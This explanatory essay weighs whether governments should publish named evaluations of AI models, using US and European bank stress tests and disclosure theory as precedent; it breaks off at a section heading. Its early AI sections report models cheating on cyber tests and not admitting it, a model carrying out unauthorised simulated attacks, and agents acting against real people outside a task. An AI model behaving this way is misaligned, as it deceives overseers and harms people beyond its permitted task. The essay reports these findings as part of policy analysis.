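# Should governments publish their evaluations of individual AI models? Evidence from bank stress tests and AI testing institutes

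## What it means for a government to publish a test result

Governments test many of the things that private firms make or do, from cars to bank balance sheets, and must decide how much of each result to publish. On 7 May 2009, during a financial crisis, US bank supervisors (public bodies that examine firms and see information the public does not) broke with a long tradition of secrecy and published test results for each of 19 large banks. Governments now test artificial intelligence models as well, and the US government seems to have moved back toward secrecy with these results. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November 2026 story by the news agency AP, described the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as having "stopped publishing its research". That slightly overstates the change, since NIST, the federal standards agency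 that houses CAISI, still lists assessments of several Chinese models that came out in the summer of 2026.

Should a government that has tested a company's AI model publish the results and name the model? The obvious precedent is the 2009 release of bank stress test results. How well it applies to AI depends partly on whether stress tests and AI evaluations produce the same kind of result.

### What the tests produce

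A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and losses come out of it first. A stress test estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical recession. Supervisors choose a scenario (how far output falls, how high unemployment goes, what happens to house prices) and estimate what the bank would lose on its loans and investments. They then set its expected earnings against those losses and check whether enough capital remains. The 2009 test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), used two scenarios, each covering two years. In the harsher one, the supervisors put Bank of America's losses at $136.6 billion and concluded that it needed another $33.9 billion of capital.

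The result is an amount of money, which depends on a lot of judgement and on the recession the test assumes. But the test assumed the same recession for all 19 banks and estimated their losses in dollars, and readers could compare each bank against the same required level of capital.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A good example is the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI (2026) ran jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and published in July. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release it as an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The testers gave it two tasks:

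- ExploitBench presents a model with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model. It never got as far as running its own code on the target, which the most capable models managed on average in 20 of the 41 cases.
- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the most capable US models step 28.5.

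The testers also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

These results are hard to sum up in a single number. On the simulated network, the model got a little over halfway through the attack on average, which sounds like failure, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The finding about safeguards belongs on a separate scale, because a model's safeguards can be weak or strong regardless of how capable it is.

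CAISI calculates a combined score for cyber capability, in which a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would, with 400 more points, solve it about 71% of the time (odds of 10 to 4). The score reflects only the tasks that went into it. Kimi K3's score is based on the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone, while the other models had done more tasks in more areas of cyber work, so CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

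A low score also does not necessarily mean that a model lacks an ability. Testers cap the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model may read and write, so its score is closer to a lower bound on its ability than to a measurement of it. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, performance kept improving up to the cap of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to improve further beyond that. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness in industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT section of the network.

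High scores can also mislead. Models sometimes pass without using the skill under test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models AISI checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Even an apparently perfect result can need many qualifications. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models succeeded in 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11 runs, and an older model in none, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But a configuration error had let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The network had no security team to respond to the attack, and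 AISI had turned off Windows' Credential Guard protection for technical reasons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these qualifications and several more. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards to see what they were capable of, so the results do not describe the models as the public gets them, as the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out.

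Bank supervisors also have assumptions to disclose, but they have a common unit and an agreed minimum, which AI testers lack. For example, no rule sets how many steps of a simulated attack are too many for a model to complete.

### Who does the testing

The Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators ran the SCAP. Banks must by law open their books to these regulators, and the 19 banks tested had to take part.

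AISI, by contrast, depends on the firms it examines. It is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests leading models before and after their release, but it relies on voluntary access, where a developer lets a government test its model without a legal duty to do so. Its published aims include working with developers, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it shares its findings with AI companies to help them strengthen their safeguards.

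CAISI also works by agreement with developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and took its present form in June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary re-established it. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it added agreements with those three developers in May 2026. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, and NIST's page on its mandate is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most of its assessments appeared under the name CAISI. Its mandate is to set up voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The mandate also covers assessing "adversary" systems from abroad.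 AP put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

Open-weight models are the exception to the need for access, because once the parameters are public a tester can download them like anyone else.

The remaining tester, the European Commission's AI Office, is the only one of the three AI bodies that can compel a developer to cooperate. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer that refuses.

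### The forms publication can take

"Publish" covers a good deal of ground. Roughly from least to most revealing, a testing body can release:

1. Nothing. The firm and perhaps other parts of government see the finding, and the public learns at most that a test took place. US bank supervisors have long treated their ratings of individual banks this way.
2. An aggregate result, which covers only a group of banks or models, or describes a trend. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of testing to describe where AI capabilities were heading in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry. The UK government's stated reasons for publishing it were transparency, public understanding and trust.
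3. An anonymised result, with a separate finding for each model under a code name. In an update of May 2024, a copy of which is on the reference site Longterm Wiki, AISI compared five models as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers could see how far apart the models were, but could not take a bad score to the company responsible.
4. A named result in words. The tester identifies the model and states the finding without figures. The opening summary of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) has this form. It reports that the model, in simulated cyber evaluations, carried out attacks nobody had authorised, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.
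5. A named result with scores, like the figures for Kimi K3 or for Bank of America.
6. A full report with a withheld annex. The public gets the scores along with the methods, the test conditions and the margins of error. The annex keeps back whatever could help an attacker, such as the details of a working technique, and goes only to the developer and to security agencies. The technical reports that AISI issues alongside its shorter posts correspond to the public part.

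The last three are all named results, that is, findings that carry the name of the bank or AI model they concern.

One document can mix named and aggregate results. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment names two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and gives their scores, but it refers to the best American models only as a group, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

The timing of publication also matters, whatever its form. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI's own deadline for releasing the weights, which no developer can take back once they are released. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised attacks before the model's public release and published its account on 28 September.

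### Whom a published result can hold to account

Without government results, outsiders depend mostly on the system card, the developer's own report on a model's tests and risks. A government result that names the model gives them something to compare with the system card. When two governments report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, people can ask Moonshot AI, its developer, to respond.

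Publication also helps outsiders hold the testing body to account. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that, during one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had taken sustained action against real people outside the task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. In October AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran and reassessed their design, and could now resume most of the work. On a smaller scale, outsiders can discount the December test result because AISI published the configuration error in that test. In the US, AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre's findings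 could be changed or toned down to suit the industry; others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Outsiders would want to see the findings to judge which view is right.

The third party is the government that acts, or fails to act, on the result. The testing body is also part of the state, but it usually has no power to act on its findings. When AISI published the December result, the response came from a different agency, the National Cyber Security Centre. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to take unneeded systems off the internet and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned them not to read the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Because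 the result was published, the public knows what the government knew and can judge whether the response was adequate.

That is harder in the US. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had not released the text. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, told AP that such decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The same AP story contrasts AI with cars, for which a single federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets the safety standards, so all three kinds of accountability involve the same agency.

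### The considerations at stake

Four considerations affect which form of publication a government should choose. First, a named result makes developers, testers and governments more accountable by letting outsiders check their claims, and it may give outsiders better grounds for believing official statements. Second, publication can create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, for instance by showing an attacker which model to use or which technique works. Third, it puts pressure on developers, who might respond by fixing the fault, training their models to do well on the test, or ending voluntary access. Fourth, some people may treat the result of a limited test as an official certificate that the product is safe.

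## How bank supervisors came to publish results bank by bank

US bank examiners grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failure) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. This rating is called CAMELS, after the initials of the six factors. Regulators keep the rating and the examination report behind it confidential from depositors and investors, and a bank may not reveal its own rating without the regulators' permission.

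Bernanke (2010), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), summarised the traditional case for this secrecy. Banks cooperate more willingly when supervisors keep their findings confidential, and investors might read too much into a few bad findings. Banks are especially vulnerable to overreaction because they lend out most of their depositors' money for years at a time and cannot repay everyone at once. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, so a bad rating could bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

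Bankers gave another reason to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), they worried that a bank that looked weaker than its rivals might offer depositors higher interest rates, which would make it even riskier.

Secrecy works less well when investors distrust all the large banks at once. By early 2009 the Treasury had put capital into US banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had guaranteed some of their debts, and the Fed was lending to them. Investors still did not know how much the banks would lose. Bernanke thought the wide range of plausible loss estimates did as much damage as the expected losses. Supervisors could see the banks' loan records, but they could narrow that range only by publishing some of what they learned.

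### From the announcement to the results

On 10 February 2009 the Treasury announced a plan to stabilise the financial system and committed, with the Fed, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to stress test the largest banks. On 25 February it set out the terms of the Capital Assistance Program. Any tested bank that needed capital and could not raise it from private investors could get it from the Treasury in exchange for preferred shares that could later become common stock. This promise of public money, the capital backstop, was in place about ten weeks before any results came out.

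Announcing the stress test did harm at first. Dugan (2010), who was Comptroller of the Currency and whose agency helped run the test, recalled in *The Stress Test Program One Year Later* that markets "simply waited and fretted" for almost three months. Investors came to see the test as a decision about which banks would survive. Analysts ran their own versions on poor data, officials said little to calm anyone, and some bank shares fell to record lows. Announcing a test without saying much about it seems to have been worse for confidence than the old secrecy.

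The plan also had critics inside the government. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, wrote in his memoir that colleagues spent hours at a White House meeting telling the president what disturbed them about it. According to the passage, which appears in Equitable Growth's *From Tim Geithner* (2014), the main policy question was what to do if the government had to take a majority stake in a bank. Geithner thought it was too late to redesign the plan, because dropping it before the results were known might cause more turmoil in the markets.

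Tarullo (2010), in *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests*, a speech he gave as a governor of the Fed, said that Fed officials had "much debated" whether to release each bank's results, and that some feared serious harm to the weaker banks. He did not say who took which side. He, Bernanke and Dugan all spoke about a year after the release, when they knew it had gone well, so an official who had opposed publication in April 2009 had little reason to say so by then.

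In late February the supervisors gave the 19 banks two scenarios. The baseline followed the consensus forecast. In the "more adverse" one, US output fell by 3.3% in the first year and recovered slightly in the second, unemployment averaged 8.9% and then 10.3%, and house prices fell by about 30% over the two years. For each of these variables, Tarullo put the chance of a worse outcome at 10 to 15%.

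The banks first estimated their own losses, using ranges that the supervisors supplied for each type of loan. The ranges were harsh, with an adverse range for credit cards, for example, of 18 to 20% of loans over two years. Most of the 19 banks still concluded at first that they needed no more capital, Fed officials told GAO. The supervisors then questioned the banks' managers, adjusted the figures and ran their own models on detailed data about the loans. More than 150 examiners, economists, lawyers and other specialists took part.

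Finally, the supervisors compared each bank's projected capital with two targets for the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, the regulators' main measure of a bank's own funds, had to exceed 6% of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Common equity, the ordinary shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses first, had to exceed 4%.

The Federal Reserve (2009) published its methodology paper on 24 April, almost two weeks before the results. Readers could therefore judge how severe the test was before they knew which banks would do badly, and the supervisors could not easily change the method afterwards to get a more convenient answer.

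The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The supervisors said they had broken with confidentiality because openness would make the test "more effective at reducing uncertainty and restoring confidence in our financial institutions". They estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. The banks would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than US commercial banks had suffered in any two-year period since 1920, including the Depression. The paper also estimated each bank's losses by type of loan and investment.

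Ten of the 19 banks fell short of the targets by a total of $185 billion, based on their capital at the end of 2008. Almost all of the shortfall was in common equity. Nearly all the banks had enough Tier 1 capital overall but relied too heavily on preferred shares and similar instruments.

By the day of publication the shortfall had fallen to $75 billion, because several banks had sold assets, exchanged one kind of capital for another or earned more than the test assumed. Much of the reduction came from Citigroup, which had arranged to exchange preferred shares for common stock, including $25 billion of preferred shares held by the Treasury. Government support had therefore helped lower the headline figure.

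Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley together raised more than $16 billion the next day. The ten banks had until 9 November to fill the gap, and in total they added more than $77 billion of common equity, about half of it by selling new shares. One of them, the car lender GMAC, could not raise enough. The Treasury closed the Capital Assistance Program on the day of the deadline without making any investments through it, but in December it gave GMAC $3.8 billion from a separate programme for the car industry.

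### Why investors believed the figures

Bernanke credited the detail of the release, which let outside analysts assess the findings themselves. They could compare the Fed's loss rates for mortgages or credit cards with their own, and the Fed judged its estimates to be near the middle of the range that other analysts had produced.

They could not redo the whole calculation, however. Bank officials complained to GAO that the Fed had not fully explained how it estimated losses. Dugan conceded that a wide range of loss rates would have been consistent with the same recession scenario. The release did let outsiders check whether the results were plausible, which appears to have been enough in May 2009.

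Reporting bad news about some very large banks also helped the supervisors. Investors would probably have dismissed the test as too easy if every bank had passed, and they could not have used the results to tell which banks to trust if every bank had failed. Tarullo listed the variation between banks among the reasons investors found the results credible.

But there is a less flattering explanation for the good reception. Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh (2009), in *Macroprudential Supervision of Financial Institutions*, a paper by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out that the results largely matched what investors already thought. The total losses looked reasonable, the banks that investors considered risky came out as risky, and the capital needs were close to expectations. The economists left open whether investors would have reacted as well to a nasty surprise.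 If they are right, the release may have worked partly by confirming the market's view, which would make it weak evidence that publication is safe when the tester knows something alarming that nobody else does. (How much investors actually learned is a question for the market studies.)

The backstop mattered because it made bad news safe to publish. Investors who read that a bank was $10 billion short knew the bank would get the money from somewhere, so they had less reason to run. Supervisors also had less reason to play down a shortfall. Dugan thought naming individual banks without this money would have been "very risky and very possibly counterproductive". AI testing bodies have no such backstop. If AISI reports that a model's safeguards are weak, it has no fund or ready-made fix to offer the developer.

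When the test came out, some academics and investors thought its adverse scenario was too mild. They were partly right, since output was weaker and unemployment higher in 2009 than the scenario had assumed. But house prices held up better, and by the end of the year the banks' loan losses were only about 40% of the two-year estimate. GAO warned against reading much into such comparisons, because losses do not arrive evenly over time.

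GMAC fared worse against its estimates. In 2009 alone it lost $2.4 billion on first mortgages, against a two-year estimate of $2 billion, and it also exceeded its two-year estimates for second mortgages and commercial property. GAO could compare each bank's losses with its estimates because the Fed had published the estimates by bank name. GAO asked the Fed to publish a final comparison after the two years ended, but later recorded that the Fed had not done so.

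### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

Many market observers told GAO that the American example had helped persuade European regulators to publish detailed results. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which brought together the EU's national supervisors, did so on 23 July 2010, and its successor, the European Banking Authority (EBA), did so on 15 July 2011. Like the Fed, both named the banks, but their findings were far milder.

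| Test | Banks with published results | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
| EU, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| EU, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |

The European results soon lost credibility because banks that had passed needed state rescues. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed in 2010. That November the Irish government, which could no longer afford to support its banks, accepted an international rescue programme of €85 billion, and by the end of the year the state had taken control of Allied Irish. In 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of about 10% in the adverse scenario, when 5% was required. In October France, Belgium and Luxembourg had to break it up, and Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion.

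One legitimate reason the 2011 shortfall was small is that the EBA counted capital that banks had raised in the first four months of the year, much as the Fed had counted Citigroup's exchange. Without that capital, 20 banks would have fallen short by a total of about €27 billion.

The treatment of government bonds is harder to defend. Investors' greatest fear was that Greece or another euro-area country would default, but neither test included a default. The 2010 test wrote down government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, and banks had classified most of theirs as long-term investments. The national supervisors who ran the tests also answered to governments whose bonds investors doubted and which would have to cover any shortfall the tests found. Europe had no common fund to recapitalise banks, so each government had to support its own, and Ireland's experience showed that this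 support could be worth little.

Dexia's failure had another cause. It depended on short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped lending. The European test measured capital, not whether a bank could keep borrowing. SCAP left out this risk too, as Hirtle and colleagues acknowledged, so an American-style test would quite possibly have passed Dexia as well. The difference in reputation between the two tests may therefore be partly luck, because no SCAP bank collapsed from a risk the test left out.

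Some German banks withheld results. In 2010 the European committee expected every bank to publish its holdings of government bonds by country, but six of the 14 German banks at first did not. German supervisors said they could not force them to, because publication required the banks' consent. In 2011 the state-owned bank Helaba withdrew its consent after the EBA refused to count part of its capital, so the EBA tested 91 banks but published results for only 90. Readers could only guess at the missing figures, and they had reason to suspect the worst. Any AI testing body that needs the developer's consent to publish a named result could face the same problem.

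The 2011 test was still useful to outsiders because the EBA published more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of government bonds by country. An analyst who thought the test too lenient could assume a Greek default and work out the effect on each bank. A list of passes alone would have been useless to anyone who rejected the EBA's conclusions.

### From emergency measure to annual routine

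In the US, nobody had yet decided whether 2009 was a precedent. In March 2010, Tarullo put forward three options. The Fed could repeat the full release, including each bank's results. It could publish only its methods and require banks to disclose more about their own risks. Or it could publish its methods along with results for the banks as a group.

Japan had tried something close to the last of these. After special inspections in 2002 and 2003, its Financial Services Agency published only totals, which showed that the inspectors had judged the banks' loans more strictly than the banks had. Many of the major banks then set aside more money for losses, and confidence in the banks seemed to improve. Tarullo thought that totals might leave investors unable to tell strong banks from weak ones. He also expected that publishing results for named banks would become less risky if the Fed did it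 often, since frequent releases would leave less room for unpleasant surprises.

Dugan disagreed. He argued that two unusual conditions, extreme uncertainty and a ready supply of public capital, had justified publishing individual banks' results in 2009. He thought future tests should normally stay confidential. A later study by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, similarly recommended publishing individual banks' results in a crisis but only aggregate results in normal times.

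In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Fed to test the largest banks every year and publish a summary of the results. The Fed did not publish individual results from its first annual review in 2011, but it has published results for each bank every year since 2012. In 2013, it revealed for the first time whether it had objected to each bank's capital plan, and banks had to publish their own loss estimates alongside the Fed's.

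The Fed did not publish its models in full, and bankers complained that they faced a "black box". In *Stress Testing Banks*, Bernanke (2013) answered that if banks knew the models, they might simply adopt them, which would make the test easier to pass and cause every bank to miss the same risks. He preferred banks to keep their own models because differences between their estimates and the Fed's can be informative.

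In June 2020 the Fed published its regular stress test results by bank, but it reported only aggregate results for an additional analysis of how banks would cope with the COVID-19 recession. The Fed thus became less specific when uncertainty was greatest, the opposite of what the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation recommends. It named banks again in the results of a second round of tests that December.

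The Fed and the EBA still publish results for named banks, but both have moved away from passing or failing them. The EBA's tests have had no pass mark since 2016. It publishes each bank's capital before and after the hypothetical recession, and supervisors use the figures in deciding how much capital to demand. Since 2020 the Fed has used a bank's projected losses to set the size of the buffer it must hold, instead of passing or failing it on the numbers. Dexia's case suggests why a regulator might want this, because people remembered that the bank had passed rather than the capital figures the EBA had published, which were not false.

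Recent disputes in the US have been about the Fed's stress-test models and scenarios, and neither side has asked the Fed to stop naming banks. In December 2024 banking and business groups sued the Fed, arguing that it had to let the public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish both and take comments on them. Governor Michael Barr opposed the proposal, arguing that it would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

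### What cannot be separated

Officials usually describe the 2009 disclosure as a success in its own right. Bernanke called SCAP "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis" because it gave investors credible information. Tarullo, in a Federal Reserve (2012) speech, treated the Treasury's promise of capital and the publication of each bank's results as serving separate purposes. But the measures came together. Investors learned a bank's shortfall and that supervisors had ordered the bank to fill it within six months, and they knew that the Treasury would provide the capital if nobody else did.

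The Capital Assistance Program closed unused, but it may still have been necessary. People do not run from a bank that they expect the government to support, so a guarantee that everyone believes may never have to pay out. The 19 banks also already held $216 billion of Treasury money from earlier programmes. The stock market had reached its lowest point in March, two months before the results came out, so some of the recovery in confidence must have had other causes.

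Europe's tests are hard to compare with SCAP because they differed in severity, completeness of disclosure and the public money behind them, all at once. The annual American tests are a closer comparison. The Fed has named banks for years without a standing promise of capital, and the runs that Dugan feared have not followed. But the banks were much stronger by then. By Bernanke's figures, the large banks' common equity rose from 5.6% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008 to 11.3% at the end of 2012, and the published results since then have mostly been reassuring. US supervisors have not yet had to publish a shortfall on the scale of 2009 without public money ready to fill it.

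## What economic theory says about publishing test results

Economists who study disclosure start from a result that favours it. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that better information never leaves a single decision-maker worse off on average, as long as learning the facts doesn't change them. This is because she can always ignore the information, as an investor can ignore a stress test result.

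In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, a review of the theory, Goldstein and Sapra (2013) pointed out that banking breaks both of Blackwell's conditions. The facts change, because managers run a bank differently when they know investors will see its results. There is also more than one decision-maker, and a depositor's best move depends on what other depositors do.

They still thought disclosure was worthwhile overall. One benefit is market discipline. Investors who can see that a bank is taking big risks will lend it less or charge it more, and managers who expect this take fewer risks. Their example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, which earned fixed interest on mortgages while the rates they paid depositors rose. The associations kept the mortgages on their books at the original value, so the losses appeared only gradually. Reporting the mortgages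 at market value would have exposed the problem earlier, when it was cheaper to fix.

Publication also disciplines the supervisor. Even if investors learn nothing new from a stress test, publishing the results lets outsiders judge the supervisor's methods and makes it harder for the supervisor to go easy on a weak bank in private, which economists call forbearance. Goldstein and Sapra suggested that SCAP may have worked largely for this reason, since officials had said in advance what a bank needed in order to pass and what would happen if it fell short.

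Most of the formal models are about the costs.

### How publication can destroy insurance

Householders can insure one another against fire only while nobody knows whose house will burn. If a reliable forecast showed which houses would burn, their owners could no longer buy insurance. Before hearing the forecast, every householder would therefore prefer that nobody publish it. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

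Banks insure one another, for example by holding deposits with each other that they can withdraw when their own customers want cash. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models what a supervisor should reveal when publication can damage such arrangements. In the model, the supervisor learns the value of each bank's assets, apart from a random part that nobody can know in advance. A bank suffers an extra loss if its assets end up worth less than a threshold. The loss might come from a run or from missing a good investment for lack of money. Banks can avoid it by trading their risky assets for a fixed amount.

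Suppose half the banks have assets worth 1.3 and half have assets worth 0.8, and nobody knows which are which. (These figures are made up and leave out the random part.) The average is 1.05, so the banks can pool their assets, end up with 1.05 each and all stay above the threshold. If the supervisor publishes each bank's value, nobody will trade on those terms with a bank worth 0.8, and half the banks suffer the extra loss. They suffer it because publication ended the insurance that pooling provided, even though no bank's loans have become any worse.

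Disclosing nothing fails when the average is below 1, because pooling would then leave every bank under the threshold. The supervisor has to reveal enough to restart trade. The best policy is to sort the banks into two groups. The upper group contains the strong banks and as many weak ones as possible while keeping its average at 1. The banks in the lower group get no insurance.

The policy gets more complicated if banks know their own value. A bank worth 1.3 may refuse to swap its assets for 1.05, and the supervisor then has to reveal more to keep the strongest banks in the pool. In the working-paper version, Goldstein and Leitner (2013) concluded that it is best to publish nothing in normal times and something, but not everything, in bad times. In the 2018 article, full disclosure, no disclosure or a single cutoff can be best, depending on the conditions, and sometimes the best rule gives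 a weaker bank a better grade than a stronger one. A supervisor would probably struggle to defend that kind of rule to a legislature.

### A hundred banks

The same logic is easier to see with a simpler question: how many banks get funded? Take 100 banks, 30 of them sound. Investors cannot tell which, and they will fund a bank only if its chance of being sound is at least 50%. (They would follow this rule if each sound bank earned them as much as each unsound bank lost them.)

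Suppose 30 of 100 banks are sound, and investors fund a bank only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. If the supervisor publishes nothing, investors see a 30% chance for every bank and fund none of them. If the supervisor names the sound banks, investors fund those 30. The supervisor can get 60 banks funded by giving the same "pass" to the 30 sound banks and 30 of the unsound ones. Investors who know this rule can work out that a bank with a pass has a 30 in 60 chance of being sound, which is just enough. If the supervisor passed one more unsound bank, the chance would fall to 30 in 61, or about 49%, and investors would fund none.

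Now suppose 60 of the 100 banks are sound. If the supervisor says nothing, investors give each bank a 60% chance of being sound and fund all 100. Full disclosure cuts the number funded to 60.

| What the supervisor publishes | Banks funded if 30 are sound | Banks funded if 60 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Every bank's true condition | 30 | 60 |
| The most generous pass investors will accept | 60 | 100 (every bank passes) |

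The coarse pass funds 60 banks instead of 30, but the extra 30 are all unsound. Investors only break even on the 60, because their losses on the unsound banks cancel their gains on the sound ones. The coarse pass is therefore a good policy only if society gains from keeping unsound banks open. It does in Goldstein and Leitner's model, because a bank that gets insurance avoids the extra loss.

A bank that passes has only a 50% chance of being sound, although the supervisor has followed an announced rule and deceived nobody. A depositor who heard on the news that her bank had passed would probably assume the chance was higher.

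The rule is also hard for a supervisor to stick to. Once investors trust the pass, the supervisor can pass another unsound bank and get it funded too, as long as nobody notices. If investors suspect this, they stop trusting the pass, and even the sound banks lose their funding. Something like this may have happened in Europe in 2010, when 84 of 91 banks passed and investors soon stopped believing the results. The supervisor could prove its honesty by publishing the figures behind each pass, but investors would then use them to pick out the sound banks, with the same outcome as full disclosure.

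### How publication can start or stop a run

Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015), in *Transparency in the Financial System*, also concluded that supervisors should reveal more in bad times than in good ones, but for a different reason. In their model, banks borrow short-term and need creditors to keep renewing their loans. Creditors who know nothing about a particular bank judge it by the state of the banking system, so they renew their loans to every bank in good times and run from every bank, including sound ones, in bad times. Publishing each bank's results therefore saves the sound banks in bad times, but in good times it starts runs on weak banks that would otherwise have survived.

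If the supervisor knows more than creditors about the state of the whole system and publishes results only when that state is bad, creditors will take the decision to publish as bad news. The supervisor is then tempted not to publish, and may withhold results when they would help most.

In June 2020 the Fed published only aggregate results for its COVID-19 analysis, as this model would predict, although nothing shows that Fed officials reasoned this way. Before the results came out, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti's *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* objected to the plan, arguing that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure" and that anything short of full transparency risked instability. There is also a good reason to publish named results every year, whatever the state of the economy, because the decision to publish then reveals nothing in itself.

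Creditors may also overreact to a published result. Goldstein and Sapra explained this with a model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which each creditor wants to be right about a bank but also wants to act as other creditors do. Each has some private information and sees the public result. The share of weight that a creditor gives to her private information is

β(1 − r) / (β(1 − r) + α)

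where β is the precision of her private information, α is the precision of the public result, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching the others. If the two sources are equally precise and she does not care what others do (r = 0), she gives each of them half the weight. If r is 0.5, the weight on her own information drops to a third, and if r is 0.8 it drops to a sixth.

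A creditor can reasonably give a public test result more weight than its accuracy alone would justify, because she can use it to infer what other creditors are looking at, which she cannot do with her private information. But when every creditor reasons this way, an inaccurate public result has far more influence than it should.

Some evidence from Argentina suggests that publishing an assessment can affect even lenders who already knew it. The country's public credit registry collected lenders' assessments of their borrowers, but until 1998 it shared only those of people and firms that owed more than $200,000 in total. It then dropped the threshold, which made public the assessments of 540,000 smaller borrowers. Goldstein and Sapra describe a study which found that lenders who already had a poor opinion of a borrower cut that borrower's credit after the announcement. These lenders had learned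 nothing new, but they presumably expected other lenders to pull back after seeing the same assessment.

Goldstein and Sapra therefore advised supervisors to publish a named bank's result only when they are confident it is precise, and to announce a remedy along with any bad news. The advice matters most for banks that have short-term debts, assets that are hard to sell quickly and many small creditors. They also noted that later work reversed Morris and Shin's conclusion for cases where society benefits when people act alike.

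Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017), in *Runs versus Lemons*, added the government's budget to the problem. Lenders who cannot tell bad borrowers ("lemons") from good ones charge everyone more, and good borrowers drop out of the market. Publishing each bank's condition solves this, but it may also start runs on the banks that look weak. A government with plenty of money can guarantee those banks, so it can risk disclosing more. In the model, governments with strong finances are more likely to run informative stress tests, and they can end up spending less than governments with weak finances.

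This fits both SCAP, which had a backstop, and the milder European tests that followed. But the paper came after these events, so the match is weak evidence for its theory.

### How firms behave when they expect publication

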